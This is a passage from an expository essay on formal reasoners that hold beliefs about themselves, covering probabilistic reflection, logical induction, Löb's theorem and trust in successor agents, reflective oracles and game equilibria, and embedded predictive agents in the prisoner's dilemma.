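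The man at the chasm is an intermediate case. With a pull of 0.01 towards success and no doubt that confidence works, his credence rises to 1. If he gives a weight of 0.1 to the hypothesis that confidence is only half as effective, his credence stops at 0.2. A stronger desire to live would raise it further, but would also pull harder on his beliefs about the chasm's width.

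## Can a formally specified reasoner have consistent beliefs about itself?

Caie's sentence A is true exactly when one's credence in it is below 0.5, and someone who knows their own credence exactly can't settle on any credence in A. In FixDT, Demski made the agent slightly unsure of its own credence. Logicians and computer scientists had already turned similar ideas into exact specifications of reasoners and proved that these reasoners can have consistent beliefs about themselves, though each specification requires giving something up.

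### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft called "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The theorem shows that a language that includes arithmetic can't contain its own truth predicate, but such a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to its sentences.

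The reasoner gives a probability P(S) to every sentence S of a language that includes the symbol P. These probabilities have to be *coherent*, meaning that we can spread a total weight of 1 over the models of the reasoner's theory so that P(S) is the weight of the models in which S is true. Contradictions then have probability 0, and the probabilities of S and not-S add to 1.

We would also like the reasoner to know its own probabilities. The obvious requirement is that, for all fractions a and b,

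if a ≤ P(S) ≤ b, then P("a ≤ P(S) ≤ b") = 1

Setting a equal to b makes the self-knowledge exact. But by the diagonal lemma, the language contains a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < ½". If P(G) < ½, the reasoner is certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) ≥ ½, the reasoner is certain of that and therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0. This is the same response function as in the ring road example, and it has no fixed point.

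The 2013 draft weakens the requirement by using intervals without their endpoints. Its *reflection principle* is

if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1

P(G) still can't be 0.49, because the reasoner would then be certain that P(G) was between 0.48 and 0.495, and so would be certain of G. It can't be 0.51 either. But it can be ½, because every open interval around ½ contains numbers both below and above ½. The reasoner is certain that P(G) is in each of these intervals, such as the one from 0.499 to 0.501, but it isn't certain whether P(G) is below ½. It gives each possibility a probability of ½, which is consistent with P(G) being ½.

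Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The reasoner assigns it a probability of 0.3, and thinks there is about a 30 percent chance that this probability is very slightly below 0.3 and a 70 percent chance that it is very slightly above.

The proof that such a reasoner exists uses a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many quantities. For each coherent P, let F(P) be the set of coherent probability functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P(S) is strictly between a and b". We want a P that belongs to F(P). Each F(P) is convex, because any weighted average of two functions that assign probability 1 to a statement also assigns it probability 1.

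The open intervals ensure that F also has a closed graph. For example, P(G) could be 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on in a sequence of functions P. The functions in each F(P) assign probability 1 to P(G) being below ½, and if they approach a limit, the limit does too. Exact self-knowledge would require the limit to assign probability 1 to P(G) being exactly ½, so the graph would not be closed. The reflection principle requires only that the limit assign probability 1 to P(G) being within any given distance of ½, and it does.

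The most visible drawback is that the reasoner can't state some of its own probabilities exactly. One commenter on the announcement considers this modest, since programmers already avoid testing whether two decimal numbers in a computer are exactly equal. Other drawbacks are harder to accept. The reasoner gives half its weight to models in which P(G) is below ½ by less than any ordinary positive fraction. A gap that small exists only in *non-standard* models of arithmetic, which contain infinitely large "numbers" as well as the ordinary ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any coherent reasoner satisfying the reflection principle gives all its weight to such models.

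Insisting on ordinary numbers also has a drawback. If a reasoner were certain of every truth about the ordinary whole numbers and of no falsehood, "has probability 1" would be a truth predicate for arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) combines this with Tarski's theorem to prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such a reasoner's probabilities, so no program can calculate them, even as the limit of a series of guesses.

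The 2013 proof doesn't give a way to calculate the reflective reasoner's probabilities either. Sam Eisenstat and a co-author later showed in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* that some reflective reasoners are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can print an endless series of estimates of each probability that converges to the right value. Nobody can tell from the series how close the estimates are at any point.

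According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a reflective reasoner must also assign probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a general reflection principle.

Many coherent reasoners satisfy the reflection principle, and some of them make bad choices. A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement describes an agent that can take either $5 or a gamble that pays $10 if a sentence H is false and nothing if H is true. H is equivalent to "P(H) < 0.1", so P(H) is 0.1 and the gamble ought to be worth $9. But the agent can be certain that it will take the $5, and also believe that if it gambled, H would probably be true. Because the agent gives gambling a probability of 0, this belief doesn't change P(H). The agent then takes the $5 for much the same reason as the robot that took the five-dollar note.

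### A market in mathematical statements

A coherent reasoner is certain of every theorem as soon as it accepts the axioms. People and computers aren't like this. Someone who knows how to calculate π may still not know whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) specifies a reasoner that can be uncertain about such things, and whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

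"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the share's price is 30 cents on day n, the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day is 0.3. A slow program keeps proving theorems as the days pass. The traders are all the fast programs that could buy and sell shares at these prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

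Suppose shares in "The nth digit of π is a 7" keep selling for 15 cents, for larger and larger n. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares earns an average of 5 cents on each and can do so forever. A logical inductor therefore has to bring the price close to 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits.

To set the day's prices, the algorithm combines the traders into one and looks for prices at which this trader can't profit. With a single sentence, let T(p) be the number of shares that the trader buys at price p, with sales counted as negative. Now let

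f(p) = p + T(p)

except that f(p) is 0 if the sum is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. At a fixed point, the trader either doesn't trade, buys at $1 or sells for nothing, and none of these can make a profit. If T is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. For this reason, Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders smoothly as the price changes. A trader can't buy 100 shares at any price below 80 cents and suddenly sell 100 at 80 cents.

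This rule matters for sentences about their own price. For each day n, there is a sentence equivalent to "The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents." At 79 cents, the sentence is true and buyers gain 21 cents a share. At 81 cents, it is false and sellers gain 81 cents a share. Traders who learn this pattern buy below 80 cents and sell above it, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents. The price gets so close that no fast program can reliably determine which side of 80 cents it is on. As the days pass, the share of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80 percent.

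Each day, the price is either below 80 cents or not, so the sentence is either true or false. Once the day is over, anyone with enough computing time can calculate the exact price and find out which, like the bystander who writes the position of Ismael's switch on a card. The market's probability is right only in the sense that nobody with limited computing time can improve on it.

Logical inductors also learn about their own prices. For example, if the price of a sentence is comfortably between 60 and 70 cents, they learn to be nearly certain that it is. They also learn to trust their later prices. Supposing that its future probability for a sentence will be more than 0.95, a logical inductor learns to give the sentence a probability of at least about 0.95. But this trust fails for some paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true if and only if the inductor's future probability for it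 is below 0.5. Supposing that this future probability will be exactly 0.5, the inductor gives the sentence a probability near 0, but supposing that it will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". Its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and it wastes computing time. It forms beliefs but doesn't choose what to do or what to think about next. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents it as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

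### What a reasoner can't prove about its own proofs

It is harder for a reasoner to justify trusting its proofs by proving that they are reliable. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which the five-and-ten robot used to get from a proof of "If S is provable in the robot's theory, then S" to a proof of S.

The proof uses a sentence similar to "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." The diagonal lemma guarantees that there is a sentence L equivalent to "If L is provable, then S."

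1. Suppose that L is provable. The theory can then prove L, and can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove S. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "If L is provable, then S is provable."
2. The theory starts with a proof of "If S is provable, then S." Together with step 1, this gives "If L is provable, then S."
3. That is equivalent to L, so the theory has proved L.
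4. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and by step 2 it proves S.

Suppose a robot controls the gates of a dam and opens a gate only after proving that doing so is safe. It plans to hand over to a faster robot that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. The first robot can't check all its successor's future proofs, so it would like to prove in advance that they will be reliable. For gate 3, it needs to prove "If my successor proves that opening gate 3 is safe, then it is safe." By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that opening gate 3 is safe. If opening gate 3 is dangerous and the robot's axioms are true, the robot can't prove the statement.

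The robot could instead choose a successor with weaker axioms, whose reliability it can prove. But that successor would need a still weaker one. Yudkowsky's announcement describes this loss of strength at each step as the problem the work on reflection was meant to solve. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds that an agent can more easily approve a particular act than every judgment its successor might make. It suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. For a machine that rewrites its own program, this could mean preventing changes to some parts of the program.

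Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The paper also shows that the theorem can be helpful. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. They can prove that if their cooperation is provable, they will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove that they will cooperate, so they do, instead of waiting for each other forever. The five-and-ten robot's proof was self-fulfilling in the same way, but it led to the worse outcome.

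Another option is to weaken the reasoner's beliefs about its beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that can believe something without believing that they know it. Their logic also doesn't guarantee that they believe that they believe it, and Löb's theorem no longer follows. Rosa, who knew her own mind perfectly, could likewise be consistent only by giving up some of her self-knowledge.

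Logical inductors rely on experience when they have no proof. As n grows, a logical inductor that starts from the axioms of arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no proof of a contradiction from those axioms has fewer than 2ⁿ symbols. The same is true with any other function of n that a program can calculate in place of 2ⁿ. But its probability that the axioms are consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 0 or 1, because the axioms can't prove or refute their own consistency.

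### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

The dam robot needed to trust another machine. An agent often needs to predict another agent that is trying to predict it. If each runs the other's program to do this, neither finishes.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A query to the oracle is a pair (M, p), where M is a program and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. It means "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

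| Probability that M outputs 1 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Yes |
| Less than p | No |
| Exactly p | Yes or no at random, with any probabilities |

Now let M be a program designed to contradict the oracle. By the recursion theorem, M can refer to its own source code. It submits the query (M, ½), then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

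- If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then q would be 1, and 1 − q would be 0.
- If 1 − q were below ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then q would be 0, and 1 − q would be 1.

So 1 − q is exactly ½, and the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin. If M used the query (M, 0.3) instead, it would output 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle would answer yes 70 percent of the time.

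M outputs 0 after every yes and 1 after every no. The oracle avoids the paradox because its answers are about M's probability, not about what M does on a particular occasion, so both answers are right. Someone who had to tell Ismael's switch which way it would go couldn't win the bet by tossing a coin, since the switch would still do the opposite each time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist, again using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. The oracle's random answers serve the same purpose as the man's indifference between Damascus and Aleppo. They allow every probability between no and yes at the point where the right answer would otherwise jump from one to the other.

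### From oracles to games

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would have won by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose randomly, giving heads and tails probability 1/2 each.

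In Fallenstein and colleagues' construction, a player with two possible acts, 0 and 1, uses a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

Here u₁ and u₀ are the expected values of acts 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is above ½ exactly when act 1 is better. The player submits the query (E, ½) and chooses act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no.

Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, let act 1 be heads, and let r and c be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's u₁ is c and u₀ is 1 − c, so the formula gives c. For the second player it gives 1 − r. If c were above ½, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and c would be 0. If c were below ½, the first player would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and c would be 1. Both cases are contradictory,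 so c is ½, and similar reasoning gives r = ½. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to queries about ties, not from any intention of the players to choose at random.

In general, the oracle answers the players' queries correctly if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Under one oracle they both keep left, under another they both keep right, and under a third each chooses at random and they collide half the time. The drivers always consult the same oracle, but the definition doesn't determine which one.

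So far, the players have known one another's programs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game can also learn to predict one another by updating their beliefs as they play. Each player must initially give some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, which Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet when everyone plays the best reply to their own beliefs. If the players consider every strategy that a computer can carry out, the best reply to those beliefs is usually one that no computer can carry out, so the players use strategies that their opponents never considered.

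*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with reflective oracles. The players consider every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. This class includes all computable strategies and the best replies to beliefs about the class itself. If the players repeat a game they know, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. It may also do so in a game they don't know, if they sometimes pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as though it were true.

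The oracle in these results is limit-computable, as are the strategies that converge when the game is unknown. A computer can approximate them, but it can't compute how good the approximation is. This improves on the original existence proof, but no one could yet use it to play a game.

### Agents that predict their own acts

Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own strategy and can predict its later moves instead of planning them all in advance. Most models of ideal agents leave the agent out of its own predictions. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is not part of these environments and does not predict its own actions as events within them.

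Having the agent predict its own actions is not enough to solve the problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that does this and prove that several of the failures critics had described do occur. One difficulty is that AIXI's behaviour isn't computable, so a world that contains AIXI isn't among the worlds it considers.

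Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use a reflective oracle so that an agent's hypotheses can include the agent itself. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including how the agent will act, and the agent predicts its observations and actions together. Its own actions can therefore be evidence about other agents. For example, if it learns that it has cooperated, it can conclude that an agent with a similar program has probably cooperated too.

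This changes what it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the rewards are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the players in Fallenstein and colleagues' construction defect even against exact copies of themselves. Under evidential decision theory, the agent instead considers its credence s that the other will do the same as it does. It expects 3s from cooperating and 5(1 − s) + s = 5 − 4s from defecting, so it cooperates if s is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Against an exact copy, s is 1, so it cooperates. The theory is as controversial here as in the Damascus case, where it led the man to stay at home.

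The agents also start out inclined to expect others to be like them, because they give shorter programs more weight, and a program that describes one kind of agent and uses the description twice is shorter than one that describes two different kinds. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents' play approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts relate to those of others.

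The word "subjective" is an important qualification, because experience corrects only the agents' predictions of what will happen. An agent that always defects never finds out what would have happened if it had cooperated, so it might wrongly believe that its copy would have defected anyway. The man at the chasm had a similar problem, and a reflective oracle doesn't solve it for either of them.

### Which reasoner is P?

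None of these constructions explains what makes a belief about the reasoner a belief about *itself*. In probabilistic reflection, the designers stipulate that the symbol P stands for the reasoner's probabilities. The reasoner could satisfy the reflection principle without recognising P as its own, just as Lingens could read his biography without recognising himself. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe come closer, because their acts and observations arrive through separate channels, and whatever appears in the channel for acts is what the agent itself does. But the designers set up that link between the channel and the agent, as Teller did by wiring in the dot for the red robot.

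Semantic descent addresses this missing connection, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. Suppose a machine reads "Machine 7's credence in this sentence is below ½" and doesn't know that it is machine 7. It can treat the sentence as a claim about another machine and settle on a credence of 0.9. This credence makes the sentence false, but the machine can't tell. Then it finds a label on its own case and concludes, "I am machine 7." Ismael's account explains what the machine has learned and why a longer description of machine 7 couldn't have taught it this. But now no credence is stable if the machine knows its exact value, so the machine needs another theory, such as probabilistic reflection or logical induction, to determine what its credence should be.
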